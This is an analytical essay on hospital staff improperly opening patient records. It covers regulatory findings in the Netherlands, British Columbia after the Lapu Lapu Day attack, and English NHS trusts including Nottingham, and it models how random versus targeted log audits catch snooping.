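The Dutch data protection regulator then examined how Haga guarded patient files in general. Its findings are in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toegang tot digitale patiëntdossiers door medewerkers van het HagaZiekenhuis* (2019), whose title means "Access to digital patient files by employees of HagaZiekenhuis". It was satisfied with much of what it saw:

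- Staff could normally open only the files of patients their department was treating. For anyone else they had to use an emergency override and give a reason. (Haga had discovered in April 2018 that it had set many of these permissions too broadly.)
- The system logged every access, with the employee, date and time.
- Haga had done enough to make staff aware of the rules.

The regulator found two faults. Staff could log in with only a user name and password, without using their staff card as a second proof of identity, and hardly anyone checked the log.

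Haga's policy was to check one randomly chosen file every two months. In practice, from January to October 2018 it checked de Jong's file on its own initiative and six more because patients or employees had asked. It found nothing irregular in those six. No software looked for outliers or raised an alarm when the number of views passed a threshold. Haga said it had been too busy with the aftermath of the breach to begin the random checks, and it did the first one in January 2019.

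Haga objected that the Dutch standard for information security in health care requires hospitals to assess logs "regularly" without giving a number. The American Security Rule uses the same word and also gives no number. The regulator answered that checks must be systematic and risk-based, and that random samples and complaints are not enough. It had held this position since 2013, when it examined several care institutions and found that none checked all its logs systematically. At most, they checked uses of the emergency override, and usually only a sample of those or after a complaint.

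The regulator fined Haga €460,000 in June 2019. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2019), the decision imposing the fine, starts from the standard amount of €310,000 for this kind of violation. It adds €75,000 because the violation was serious and prolonged, and another €75,000 because Haga had been particularly negligent, having seen the de Jong breach and still not fixed either fault. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Haga also faced €100,000 for every two weeks that it missed the October deadline for improvements, up to €300,000. The hospital lodged an objection to the fine, calling it much too high, according to the Dutch trade publication Computable.

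Haga had also argued that the missing measures did not cause the breach. This is at least partly right about the login, since a second proof of identity does not stop a nurse who logs in as herself. It does make it harder to log in as someone else, as Lawanda Jackson did at UCLA with her supervisor's password, which makes the names in the log more reliable. Reviewing the logs might have deterred some of the 85 staff if they had seen colleagues caught, but nobody can know how many.

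The regulator soon had a second case at OLVG, an Amsterdam hospital with about 500,000 patients a year and 5,890 employees. OLVG had reported two breaches in which staff and working students had looked at patient files, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021). A member of the public had also tipped off the regulator, and there had been press reports. The regulator fined OLVG €440,000 for failing to do enough between 2018 and 2020 to keep unauthorized employees out of medical files, Computable reported. OLVG admitted that its arrangements had been inadequate but was disappointed by the size of the fine.

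### What six random files a year can catch

Haga's numbers make it possible to work out how little its policy could have found. Suppose a hospital has $N$ patient files and reviews $n$ of them a year, chosen at random. If someone snoops in one file, the probability that the hospital reviews that file is

$$P = \frac{n}{N}.$$

Haga planned to review six patient files. In 2017 it had about 28,500 admissions, 158,000 first outpatient visits and 52,000 emergency consultations. Some patients came more than once, so the exact number of files is unknown. Counting only the admissions, $N = 28{,}500$, gives each file a 6/28,500 chance of being reviewed, or 1 in 4,750, which probably overstates the chance. Counting all three kinds of visit as separate patients makes it 1 in 39,750.

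With a 1 in 4,750 chance each year, Haga's random checks would have taken an average of 4,750 years to reach de Jong's file. In Yan and colleagues' model, deterring a snooper at those odds would take a punishment about 4,750 times as large as the snooper's gain from looking.

Someone who snoops in more files is easier to catch. For $k$ files, the probability that the hospital reviews at least one is approximately

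$$P_k = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^k.$$

The table applies both formulas to Haga's 28,500 admissions, with $k = 18$, the average for the Yakima guards. The last column uses Haga's rough estimate that the first steps of a check take one employee eight hours, because someone must decide for each line of the log whether the user was on the patient's treatment team.

| Files reviewed per year | Chance of reaching one snooped file | Chance of reaching at least one of 18 | Hours for the first steps |
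|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.02% | 0.4% | 48 |
| 60 | 0.2% | 3.7% | 480 |
| 600 | 2.1% | 32% | 4,800 |
| 2,850 | 10% | 85% | 22,800 |

Haga would need about 14 people working full time on the first steps alone to have a one-in-ten chance of reviewing a single snooped file. A complete check takes two to three times as long. But the first row also makes Haga's complaint about the workload look weak. Checking six files a year came to 48 hours of initial work, or at most about 144 hours for complete checks, in a hospital with 28,500 admissions. The regulator pointed out that Haga had offered to check every use of the emergency override by hand each week, so it could surely manage more than six ordinary files a year.

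Reviewing random files is much more likely to catch bulk theft. Suppose Memorial had a million patient files (an invented figure). The stolen login opened 80,000 people's records, so each file drawn at random would have had an 8% chance of showing that login. A review of six files would have had a 39% chance of including at least one such file, and a review of 24 files a chance of about 86%. The reviewer would still have had to realize that the name belonged to somebody who had left.

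### Choosing the files

Random checks find few cases of snooping because nobody has snooped in most of the files they reach. Let $p$ be the share of all files that somebody has snooped in, and $q$ the share among files an auditor picks deliberately. Reviewing $n$ files then finds $np$ snooped files on average if the draw is random and $nq$ if the auditor chooses. Doubling $n$ doubles both the number of snooped files found and the work, while raising $q$ increases the number found for the same work.

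Suppose, with invented numbers, that $p$ is 1 in 1,000 and that $q$, for patients in the news, is 1 in 5. Reviewing six random files a year would find a snooped file about once every 167 years, and reviewing twelve would find one about every 83 years. Reviewing six files a year from patients in the news would find 1.2 snooped files a year. Finding that many by random sampling would take 1,200 files and 9,600 hours a year.

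Nobody has measured $p$ and $q$ at these hospitals, and the published cases exaggerate the difference between them. Auditors look at famous patients' files and reporters write about them, so snooping there is more likely to come to light. Haga's experience in 2018 offers only very thin evidence of a difference. It checked one file because of its many views and found 85 snoopers, and it checked six files on request and found none. Six files are too few to show much, because even if people had snooped in 39% of the files that patients and employees ask about, six in a row would come up clean about one time in twenty.

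Fame is also only one way to choose. The other cases suggest searches that a computer could run over the whole log, so that the number of files hardly matters:

- logins of people who have left, at the hospital or at an affiliated office (Memorial and BayCare)
- job titles that have no business with a category of information, such as security guards in treatment notes (Yakima)
- files that far more employees have opened than the patient's care would explain (Haga)
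- every use of an emergency override, which the Dutch regulator accepted as sufficient for those files if Haga checked it weekly

In the third search, a plain ranking by number of views would put the sickest patients at the top, because many users also open a patient's file during a long stay in intensive care. An auditor would have to compare each file with those of patients who had similar care.

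Random checks are still useful because an employee who knows how the hospital chooses files can avoid those files, but can't predict a random draw. A random sample is also the only one of these methods that can estimate how common snooping is, though it has to be far larger than six. If the hospital checked 300 random files and found no snooping, it could be fairly confident that people had snooped in fewer than 1% of all its files.

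None of the four searches would find the Finnish nurse's colleagues if they worked on the ward treating her and each opened her chart once. They would be current staff with suitable job titles, would not need an override, and would each add only one name to the list.

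## Vancouver, 2025: snooping after the Lapu Lapu Day attack

In 2025, hospitals around Vancouver had to decide quickly which patient files to audit. On April 26, a man drove an SUV into the crowd at a festival for Lapu Lapu Day, a Filipino holiday, killing 11 people and injuring dozens. Thirty-two people, including some who died, went to hospitals and other facilities. Staff with no work-related reason to do so began opening their records the same day. Within two days, privacy offices were monitoring the records, and they eventually identified 36 people who had snooped. Michael Harvey, British Columbia's information and privacy commissioner, investigated the breaches, and his office published the findings in *Privacy breaches following the Lapu Lapu Day Festival* (2026).

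### Who looked, and why

The breaches involved three public health authorities (Vancouver Coastal Health, Fraser Health and the Provincial Health Services Authority) and Providence Health Care, a non-profit that runs hospitals and supplies records staff to the other three. Together they found 71 improper accesses to the records of 16 of the 32 patients. Of the 36 snoopers, 35 worked for these organizations and one was an assistant in a doctor's office who had a login to Fraser Health's system. Outside accounts of this kind were also misused at Memorial and BayCare in Florida.

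The information the snoopers saw ranged from names, birth dates and addresses to diagnoses, medications, lab results and case notes. One employee opened nine patients' information in a single day, and another returned repeatedly to one patient's file. Two shared what they had read with colleagues.

The authorities asked the employees why they had looked. This table combines some of the commissioner's smaller categories:

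| Stated reason | Provincial Health Services | Fraser Health | Vancouver Coastal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 31 | 2 | 3 | 36 |
| Personal concerns about the victims, such as preparing to care for them | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Concern for their own community | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emotional distress or grief | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| A work reason, which the authority rejected | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
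| Denied opening the records | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A patient's relative or friend had asked | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown, because no interview was possible | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 55 | 7 | 4 | 66 |

The commissioner describes these as reasons for each access, but they add up to 66, not 71. Since some employees gave more than one reason, the total should if anything be above 71. The health authorities most likely counted differently. Fraser Health had seven snoopers and lists seven reasons, and Vancouver Coastal had four of each, so both probably counted people. Provincial Health Services had 26 snoopers and lists 55 reasons, so it probably counted accesses.

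Either way, curiosity accounts for a little over half of the answers. People who admit to curiosity are probably telling the truth, since it is no defense. Those who said they were worried about the victims or their community are harder to judge, because that answer sounds better in a disciplinary interview. Someone who planned to pass the information to a reporter is unlikely to have said so.

The seven work reasons would cause an auditor the most trouble. Employees said, for example, that a supervisor had told them to look, that they were preparing a task for a later date, or that they were looking for educational purposes. Any of these could be a valid reason in other circumstances.

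The snoopers' jobs were as follows:

| Job | People |
|---|---|
| Nurse | 15 |
| Administrative support worker | 13 |
| Medical student | 2 |
| Assisted living worker, clinical assistant, clinical fellow, nursing aide, office assistant, patient liaison, pharmacist | 1 each |
| Total | 37 |

The total is 37 because one person snooped at two health authorities. Unlike Yakima's security guards, most of these people plainly needed access to some patients' records, so a search for staff whose jobs don't require chart access would have missed them. Harvey did recommend that the authorities check for access rights that staff had inherited or received by mistake.

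### How the auditors found them

The authorities found the snooping through targeted audits of the victims' records. The steps varied a little from one organization to another:

1. Vancouver Coastal, Fraser Health and Providence flagged a patient's record as soon as they had a name, either when the patient was admitted or when the media published it. Fraser Health began its watch list on April 28. On the same day, Vancouver Coastal warned Provincial Health Services of possible breaches in a records system they shared, and Provincial Health Services started its own audits.
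2. Privacy staff pulled a list of everyone who had opened a flagged record and some of what they did there, such as viewing, changing or printing. They did this daily in some places and weekly in others, for between a week and a month after the attack.
3. They compared each access with the employee's shifts, work site and usual pattern of access, and checked whether the employee belonged to the patient's care team or otherwise supported the patient's care.
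4. If that didn't settle the matter, they asked the employee's supervisor whether the job had required the access.
5. They then interviewed the employee, often with human resources involved. Only one employee denied opening the files.

Steps 3 to 5 establish the reason for each access, which an access log does not record. The work was slow because the audit reports ran to thousands of lines and staff went through them largely by hand. The authorities spotted suspicious accesses promptly but confirmed some of them only months later. In the meantime, a suspected employee might still have been able to open records, and nobody knew whether they had told anyone what they had read. Harvey thought the investigations should have been faster, but he accepted that many people really had treated these patients and that the authorities had to be sure before punishing anyone.

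The authorities are introducing software that compares record accesses with rules about normal behavior and raises alerts in real time. This should speed up the third step, although people will still have to check whether the alerts are right.

The count of 36 is probably too low. A nurse who was on shift in the right building and had treated similar patients all week could open one more chart out of curiosity and pass every comparison in step 3. Audits that stopped after a week would also have missed anyone who first looked in the second week.

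### Earlier Canadian cases

Saskatchewan monitored the records of people involved in a disaster before British Columbia did. In April 2018 a bus carrying the Humboldt Broncos, a junior hockey team, crashed there, killing 16 people. The provincial health agency began monitoring the patients' profiles three days later because it expected snooping. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Doctors snooped in Humboldt Broncos records* (2019), the province's privacy commissioner found that eight people had improperly opened the records of 10 team members.

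Nova Scotia's health authority also caught eight employees snooping when it monitored records connected with the April 2020 mass shooting in the province. It then checked what else they had opened and found that some had been looking up friends, colleagues and acquaintances for years. The investigation found more than 1,200 breaches affecting 270 people (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for Nova Scotia, *Commissioner's investigation calls for Nova Scotia Health to take action*, 2023).

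This makes a targeted audit much more valuable. Auditors can't search for every employee who looks up a friend, but some of those employees may also open the record of someone in the news, which auditors are watching. Random checks would probably have missed most of the friends, colleagues and acquaintances whose records were opened in Nova Scotia. Harvey counted only accesses to the records of the attack's victims, so we can't tell from his figures whether any of the 36 people in British Columbia had similar histories. The authorities put the people they disciplined under additional monitoring.

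### Training, notices and locks

Every snooper except the assistant in the doctor's office had completed mandatory privacy training, which covered snooping and its consequences. Training therefore isn't sufficient to prevent snooping, but this is little evidence about whether it helps. If nearly all staff have taken the training, nearly all snoopers will have too, even if it has stopped most would-be snoopers.

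Staff may also have known less about the auditing than they should have. They all signed confidentiality agreements, but only one of the three authorities mentioned in its agreement that it monitored and recorded use of its systems. In Yan and colleagues' model, an audit deters only people who know it might happen. Harvey recommended that both the training and the agreements include a plain statement that use is monitored.

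The authorities also sent reminders. Vancouver Coastal issued a memo on April 28 or 29 (the commissioner gives both dates), and the others had sent theirs by May 1. Arnold (2026), head of the UK's data protection regulator, wrote *Curiosity is not an excuse* after similar incidents in Nottingham and Southport. He calls timely messages from senior leaders an effective deterrent but gives no figures. In Vancouver, the first improper accesses came before any memo.

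Most of the records systems had attestation notices. In Cerner, the electronic health record system that Vancouver Coastal, Provincial Health Services and Providence use, employees must confirm a clinical or other legitimate relationship with the patient before a record opens. A number of the snoopers confirmed one falsely. The notices still had some use, because the authority could show that an employee had claimed a need to see the record, which makes it harder for them to claim they opened it by accident.

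Notices seemed to work better at Fraser Health. On May 8 it added a pop-up to the victims' files in its Meditech system, saying that the chart was confidential. Employees had to accept it before continuing. The commissioner reports no improper access after that.

Habit is a plausible explanation for the difference. Cerner's declaration is routine, and Vancouver Coastal thought employees might have become used to clicking on it. When a pop-up appears on only a few files, the user can infer that somebody is paying attention to this patient. Provincial Health Services is building a "sensitivity alert" on the same principle for mass casualty incidents. It will warn users of enhanced monitoring, and only the privacy department will be able to remove it.

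Some files were fully locked to everyone without special access, and none of these had a reported breach. The authorities didn't lock the rest because locking a file can harm the patient, especially in an emergency. Tricia Ralph, Nova Scotia's commissioner, nonetheless favors locks in the long run. She recommended that the province's health authority see whether it could restrict detailed records to staff with an active clinical relationship to the patient. That would require an up-to-date list of the staff treating each patient, which hospitals have found hard to draw up.

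### Why the pop-up may deserve less credit

Fraser Health added its pop-up 12 days after the attack, when most people who were going to snoop had probably already done so. It is unclear how many more would have looked without it.

CP24, a Canadian news channel, reported that seven Fraser Health staff had opened the records of four patients. Suppose the number of new snoopers per day halves every $h$ days. If seven people looked in the first 12 days, the number one would expect afterwards, with no pop-up at all, is

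$$E = \frac{7}{2^{12/h} - 1}.$$

If people decide independently, the chance that nobody looks after day 12 is about $e^{-E}$. The values of $h$ below are invented:

| Days for interest to halve | Further snoopers expected | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 63% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 6 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 12 | 7.0 | 0.1% |

The pop-up looks very effective if interest faded slowly. But interest probably faded quickly, in which case Fraser Health could easily have seen no more snooping whatever it did. HHS's findings about Britney Spears's second stay at UCLA cover only its first three days, although that may be partly because people were being fired for looking.

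Harvey collected the date and location of each improper access, which could help settle whether the new pop-up at Fraser Health reduced snooping. If snooping at Provincial Health Services had also stopped by about May 8, without a new pop-up, the one at Fraser Health probably made little difference. But he published only the date of the first breach at each authority. He also doesn't say how many employees saw a notice and turned back, which would help too. He thinks the notices at Vancouver Coastal and Provincial Health Services probably did deter some people.

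The statistical evidence for locking files is just as weak. The commissioner doesn't give the number of locked files, and the authorities locked them where they could, not at random. But locking needs less statistical support, because people can't read a file they can't open. A snooper who is locked out may still look elsewhere. At UCLA, most of the staff who looked up Spears in 2008 couldn't reach her psychiatric records and found older records instead. The snoopers in British Columbia used several databases, so locking a file in one of them might not have been enough.

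A warning can also arrive after the access, by email, and a 2018 trial tested that with a proper control group.

### Whether to tell the patients

Fraser Health told two patients, and the representative of a patient who had died, that staff had looked at their records. Vancouver Coastal and Provincial Health Services did not notify anyone at first.

Under British Columbia's Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act, a public body must notify the people affected by a breach if the breach could reasonably be expected to cause them significant harm, such as identity theft or serious humiliation. Notice is not required if it could be expected to cause immediate and grave harm to someone's health or safety.

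The authorities didn't think the breaches met the threshold, because they had contained the breaches and found no sign of malice. Provincial Health Services added that the information might not have included anything stigmatizing and that the media had already reported some of the injuries. Both Provincial Health Services and Vancouver Coastal also feared that a letter would traumatize people again. In Global News' *After tragedy, Lapu Lapu victims were victims of 'snooping' at hospitals*, Harvey said they worried about harming patients again by telling them something they didn't need to know. He accepted that the concern was genuine.

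He disagreed with them about the law. The test requires more than a mere possibility of harm but less than a probability. He thought people who had already violated the law, their professional duties and the hospital's safeguards could not be relied on to keep quiet. Two of them had told colleagues, and the public was still very interested in the attack. He also saw no evidence that the notices would do immediate and grave harm, as the exception requires, though any notice of a breach is stressful.

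The evidence that harm was likely is a bit thin, since the known disclosures went only to colleagues. Harvey's argument that patients are the best judges of their own risk seems stronger to me than his prediction, because it doesn't depend on what happens in a typical case.

A patient, unlike the privacy office, may know that an estranged relative works at the hospital. But the regulation doesn't require notices to name the snooper, so the patient would still have to ask.

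Harvey also pointed out that the argument about causing patients stress "can too easily obstruct the accountability of public bodies". A hospital that withholds bad news from patients also avoids their complaints.

The commissioner's office confirmed to Follett Hosgood (2026), in *Health-Care Workers 'Snooped' Records of Lapu Lapu Victims*, that the authorities had notified everyone affected by the time the findings came out in February 2026. RJ Aquino, who chairs the group that organized the festival, told her that people who didn't know whether staff had seen their information were anxious, and that some feared for their safety. Much of this distress came from not knowing who was affected, and an early letter would have reduced that uncertainty.

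### Reasonable safeguards, late notice

Harvey found that all three health authorities had reasonable safeguards against snooping, even though staff had snooped on half of the patients. The law requires reasonable security arrangements, and he wrote, "Reasonableness does not mean perfection." The authorities had training, policies, role-based access, notices, logs and audits, and they used the audits within days. But he found that they had broken the law by notifying patients and his office too late. Vancouver Coastal reported its first breach to him on April 30, but Fraser Health and Provincial Health Services did not report theirs until May 30.

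A commissioner who treated every discovered snooper as proof of bad safeguards would give hospitals a reason not to look for snoopers, though one could object that safeguards that fail for half the patients are not reasonable in any ordinary sense. The Dutch regulator drew a similar line at HagaZiekenhuis. It fined the hospital for hardly ever checking its log and for weak logins, not for the 85 people who had opened one file.

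Harvey was less satisfied with the punishments. Most of the snoopers received suspensions of one to 10 days. Others received letters or lost their jobs, and two resigned. He wanted hospitals to lean toward stronger discipline and to report suspensions and dismissals for snooping to the bodies that license nurses, doctors and pharmacists, as Ontario requires. The authorities had not always done so. The Vancouver figures don't show that harsher punishment would have stopped more people, and UCLA's experience in 2008 gives some reason to doubt it.

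In November 2026 the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for BC announced that the health authorities had carried out all nine of Commissioner Harvey's recommendations (*Information and Privacy Commissioner confirms health authority updates following snooping incidents*, 2026). Harvey based this on updates from the authorities themselves, and he warned that there was "no cure-all for snooping". He was still waiting for the government to require reports to the licensing bodies and to clarify who is accountable when public and private organizations share records.

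That February, a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, in the north of the province, had killed nine people and sent two badly injured young people to hospital. About a week later, Harvey told Follett Hosgood that his office had received no reports of snooping. The health authority there knew about the Vancouver breaches and may have been better prepared. But a week is too short to tell, because two of the three Vancouver-area authorities had taken more than a month to report their breaches.

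## England, 2023 to 2026: the Nottingham, Southport and Cambridge cases

After three killings in Nottingham in June 2023, the hospital that had received the victims took 20 months to start checking who had opened their files, and it did so only because the families' lawyers had asked. Around Vancouver, privacy staff were checking victims' files within two days of the attack. Two similar cases, in Liverpool and Cambridge, became public in 2026. By the end of that year, the head of the health service and the data protection regulator had both written to hospital leaders demanding improvements.

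### Nottingham

On June 13, 2023, Valdo Calocane killed Barnaby Webber, Grace O'Malley-Kumar and Ian Coates and seriously injured three other people. All six victims went to the emergency department of the Queen's Medical Centre. The hospital belongs to Nottingham University Hospitals, which has about 19,000 staff and is one of the trusts through which the National Health Service (NHS) runs hospitals in England. *First Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* (Shehmar, 2026) gives the trust's account to the public inquiry into the attacks. Shehmar became the trust's medical director a year after the attacks and later led its response to the snooping.

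The trust took no special steps to protect the six files. It relied on passwords, job-based permissions, training and general warnings at login. No warning appeared when a user opened a patient's record. The log recorded every access, but nobody searched it for these patients until late 2024.

In October 2024, after the families' lawyers wrote to it, a second trust, Nottinghamshire Healthcare, asked Nottingham University Hospitals to check whether any of its staff working in the Queen's Medical Centre's emergency department had opened the files of the three people who died. The two trusts exchanged e-mails about the request for most of the month. In November, Nottingham University Hospitals ran the search, answered that none of the other trust's staff had opened the files, and closed the case. It apparently did not check the results for its own staff, though it asked Nottinghamshire Healthcare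 to get in touch if it came across any.

In December the other trust realized that one doctor worked for both organizations. Its data protection officer raised this with the data protection office in Nottingham. Separately, its medical director contacted the Nottingham hospital's Caldicott Guardian, the senior person every NHS body must appoint to protect patients' confidentiality, but did not mention the attacks. For weeks, the people handling each inquiry did not know about the other. The Nottingham data protection office also had to work out who should investigate a temporary doctor with no line manager.

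The log showed that the doctor opened all three patients' files on June 19, 2023, during a night shift in acute medicine, six days after the patients died. The Caldicott Guardian did not check the log for access by other staff until February 12, 2025, 610 days after the attack, and reported 20 to 30 probable improper accesses that same day.

Even then, the trust checked only the files of the patients who had died. It checked the survivors' files in March 2025, when solicitors for two of them wrote to ask. It identified the third survivor from media reports, and it found suspicious accesses in all three files.

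The delay made the accesses harder to judge, because managers in 2025 had to ask people why they had opened a file in June 2023. Some of those people had left or were on long-term leave. A nurse might well have forgotten her reason, but one who had snooped could also claim to have forgotten.

Shehmar doubts that routine checks would work at a trust this large, whose systems add around 350 million database rows a day. That volume is a fair argument against reading the whole log, but a weak one against searching it for six names. The Caldicott Guardian's first screening, which covered three of those names, took a day. The trust also had reason to worry about unauthorized access, because its data protection officer raised concerns about it in a briefing to the audit committee dated June 15, 2023, two days after the attack.

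### Who had a reason to look

The trust investigated in two stages. A manager first interviewed each person about their reasons, and a group of senior staff compared the answers with shift patterns and lists of people who had provided care. Anyone the group could not clear went on to a formal investigation by an outside consultant. Shehmar (2026), in *Second Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar*, gives the results up to February 2026:

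- For the three people who died, the trust found 98 staff who had opened the files. It accepted 50 of them as legitimate and investigated 48 formally. Nine of the 48 turned out to have no case to answer, and four investigations were unfinished.
- For the three survivors, an audit gave 294 results, and 164 people had to explain themselves. Managers had interviewed 139, of whom the group cleared 79 and sent 60 to formal investigation.
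- The trust then searched further systems to make sure that it had captured every access, and it was still working through what it found.

A barrister reviewed the cases of the 50 people the trust had cleared and saw no reason to reopen any of them. This is useful reassurance, because the trust had been judging its own staff. However, the families wanted to see his reasoning on each person, and the trust refused, citing staff privacy.

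*Nottingham Hospitals confirms first outcomes of inappropriate access investigations*, published by Nottingham University Hospitals in May 2026, announced 11 dismissals and action against 14 other people. By the autumn, the trust had dismissed 15 people and given 15 final and two first written warnings, according to Eastern Eye.

The trust has checked the victims' files every two weeks since the discovery and found no new improper access. This is weak evidence that the warnings and dismissals worked, because by 2025 the cases were no longer recent news and staff knew the files were being monitored.

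The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, took no action over the files of the people who died because UK data protection law covers only the living. The ICO suggested that the trust consider going to the police instead. The law did cover the survivors, but the trust had not yet checked their files.

### Southport and Cambridge

In July 2024 an attacker killed three girls and injured 10 other people at a children's dance class in Southport, near Liverpool. In May 2026 the public learned that dozens of staff in Liverpool had improperly opened victims' records, a story the New Statesman credits to the *Health Service Journal*. The hospitals had known for some time. The ICO told GB News that University Hospitals of Liverpool Group had contacted it after identifying the access (*Southport survivor 'devastated' after NHS workers accessed victims' hospital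 records without reason*), and the trust said it had put the staff concerned through disciplinary processes.

The Cambridge case came to light much faster. In June 2026 a three-year-old boy was hurt after falling into a crocodile pit in Cambridgeshire, and about 40 staff at Cambridge University Hospitals opened his file. The trust reported itself to the ICO the same month and began checking whether all of them had a legitimate reason, according to Henrys (2026), in *NHS staff snooping on medical records is ‘disgraceful breach of patient trust’*. (The trust had also recently dismissed five people for snooping, but that was a separate matter.)

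Forty people in the Cambridge log is not an alarming number in itself, since so many staff are involved in one patient's care. About a fifth of the audit results for the Nottingham survivors led to a formal investigation. The same share in Cambridge would be eight people, though the real number could be none. The headline figure in such cases is usually the number of people in the log, which the hospital can count in minutes, whereas finding out how many of them were snooping takes months.

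### What 3,029 incidents measure

The Press Association, a news agency, used freedom of information law to ask 143 English hospital and ambulance trusts how often staff had improperly opened patients' records. Eastern Eye reports a total of 3,029 incidents from 2021–22 to 2025–26. Only 79 trusts gave exact figures. The other 64 gave no figures or estimates such as "fewer than five".

The average is about eight incidents per trust per year. Ten trusts account for nearly half of the total, led by University Hospitals of Morecambe Bay with 242, West Suffolk with 213 and Northumbria Healthcare with 195. It would be a mistake to read these as the trusts with the nosiest staff. Write $S$ for the number of improper accesses at a trust, $d$ for the share of them that it notices, and $F$ for the legitimate accesses that it flags and counts anyway. The trust then reports

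$$R = dS + F.$$

Only $S$ measures snooping. Here are two trusts with invented numbers:

| | Trust A | Trust B |
|---|---|---|
| Improper accesses ($S$) | 200 | 50 |
| Share noticed ($d$) | 5% | 60% |
| Legitimate accesses counted ($F$) | 0 | 20 |
| Incidents reported ($R$) | 10 | 50 |

Trust B has a quarter of the snooping but five times as many recorded incidents. Some real trusts have explained their own high counts in a similar way. Milton Keynes University Hospital attributed its count of 94 incidents to strong monitoring. The East of England Ambulance Service, which had 182, audits who opens the records of emergency calls and found that many of the accesses it had flagged had proper operational reasons. Trusts with high counts have an interest in explaining them this way, but the explanation is probably true for at least some of them.

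Trusts also disagree about what to count. The Queen Elizabeth Hospital in King's Lynn recorded 107 cases between 2024 and 2026, and in 106 of them a member of staff had opened their own record. NHS England, which leads the country's health service, treats this as unlawful in *Stopping unlawful access to records*, along with opening the record of a friend or relative. But staff who look up their own blood tests have not invaded anyone's privacy, so only one of the 107 cases is the kind that worries patients.

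Nottingham University Hospitals does not appear among the ten highest counts, though it had sanctioned 32 people over the attacks alone. Either it gave no exact figure or it counted in a different unit. It sent the ICO one report about the people who died and another about the survivors, so counting by report would make the whole affair two incidents.

A count of improper accesses can also stay low because nobody wants to know the true number. The Nottingham Inquiry heard a similar story about police officers who had viewed footage without a policing reason. Rayo's *The Nottingham Inquiry has heard that a constable accessed ‘distressing’ footage* quotes an e-mail in which a detective sergeant predicted that "there will be countless officers that have looked without a policing purpose". The sergeant suggested auditing the systems, but a more senior officer rejected the idea because it would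 be a "massive" task.

### Too few people to check the alerts

The people who deal with snooping may know why hospitals miss it, even if the counts can't show how much there is. Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, advises the English health service on confidentiality. Her office interviewed privacy staff and Caldicott Guardians, held workshops with them, and published the findings as *Confidentiality Matters* on November 30, 2026. Byrne introduces the findings in the National Data Guardian's *The difficult reality of inappropriate access to health and care records* (2026).

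The study groups what these people said into nine themes. Byrne draws attention to several problems that run through them:

- Privacy teams and personnel departments often have different priorities after a breach. They work under different rules and pressures, and this affects how a hospital handles the case.
- Some hospitals have software that flags suspicious accesses but lack the staff to check the alerts.
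- Hospitals often learn of snooping only when a patient complains or a colleague notices something, so nobody knows its true scale.
- Staff snoop in very different circumstances, from concern for someone to malice, and Byrne doubts that a single response can suit them all.

The study has no figures on how common any of this is. Its participants managed breaches, so they are well placed to describe understaffed privacy offices, but they also have a reason to do so. They are probably less reliable on what snoopers are thinking. Byrne offers the findings as insight and makes no recommendations.

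The Nottingham trust had considered an alert system called FairWarning some years earlier but rejected it because it returned too many results. In January 2026 its executives agreed to pay for monitoring software and to work out how large a team they would need to follow up the alerts. The team matters as much as the software unless the software can rule out most legitimate accesses by itself, which researchers in Michigan have tried to achieve. Shehmar also argues that the people checking alerts need clinical knowledge to judge whether a given specialist would plausibly see a patient with a given condition.

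### Orders from the top

In July 2026 Jim Mackey, the chief executive of NHS England, wrote to every trust. His letter, *Preventing unlawful access to patient records*, came with guidance for staff, patients and privacy teams, and posters and screensavers with the slogan "Don't let curiosity kill your career". He asked trusts to educate their staff and to be tough on those who snoop.

He went further in September. Eastern Eye reports that he told trusts to suspend anyone suspected of snooping immediately and to cut off their access to computer systems during the investigation. This closes a gap that Vancouver had left open. But it makes the standard for suspicion very important. Nottingham's figures for the three people who died show what a trust would have done to innocent staff by suspending them at different points:

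| When the trust suspends | Staff suspended | Cleared by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as a name appears in the log | 98 | 59 (60%) |
| After the manager's interview and the group's review | 48 | 9 (19%) |

Suspending everyone in the log would be unreasonable. But even if the trust had suspended staff at the later point, about one in five of them would have been innocent, and that share may rise as the remaining cases finish. Some of the 48 would have been off work for more than a year, because the trust began interviewing in February 2025 and planned disciplinary hearings until April 2026.

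In November, the ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, wrote to more than 200 health leaders across the UK, according to the ICO's *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026). He asked each of them to confirm personally that their organization controls who can see records, monitors for suspicious access, makes sure staff know the rules, and acts when something goes wrong. Leaders who had not reviewed these matters in the past six months had three months to do so.

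This makes it harder for a chief executive to claim ignorance later, but it is easy to answer yes to the questions. In early 2023 Nottingham could have pointed to permissions by job, annual training, a disciplinary policy and a complete log. Asking when somebody had last searched the log without a complaint to prompt them would have revealed more.

Criminal prosecution is unlikely, and for most staff the main risk is losing their job. The ICO has prosecuted 16 health care workers for this kind of offense in ten years, while hospitals and other health bodies sent it more than 300 reports of unauthorized access between January and mid-October 2026.

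### Reading your own log

Patients in England can obtain the access logs of their records by making a subject access request, a legal demand for a copy of the personal data an organization holds about them. Rebecca Matthews, who had maternity care at Oxford University Hospitals until 2022, made one after co-founding a campaign about the quality of that care. According to the New Statesman, she received 201 pages covering every access since 2021.

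Matthews accepts that many of the entries are legitimate. She picked out others by comparing their dates with events in her own life:

- A nurse opened her record two days after the campaign's Facebook page went live in June 2024.
- Several weeks later, two consultant obstetricians who had never treated her opened it within three hours of each other.
- On the day in November 2025 when the New Statesman and Channel 4 News published an investigation of the trust's maternity care, a senior midwife who had not treated her spent more than two hours in it.

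An auditor with the same log would have struggled to find these accesses, because she had been a maternity patient and maternity staff opening her record would not have looked odd. Only someone who knew the campaign's calendar would have seen a pattern. James Tenney had the same advantage at UCLA.

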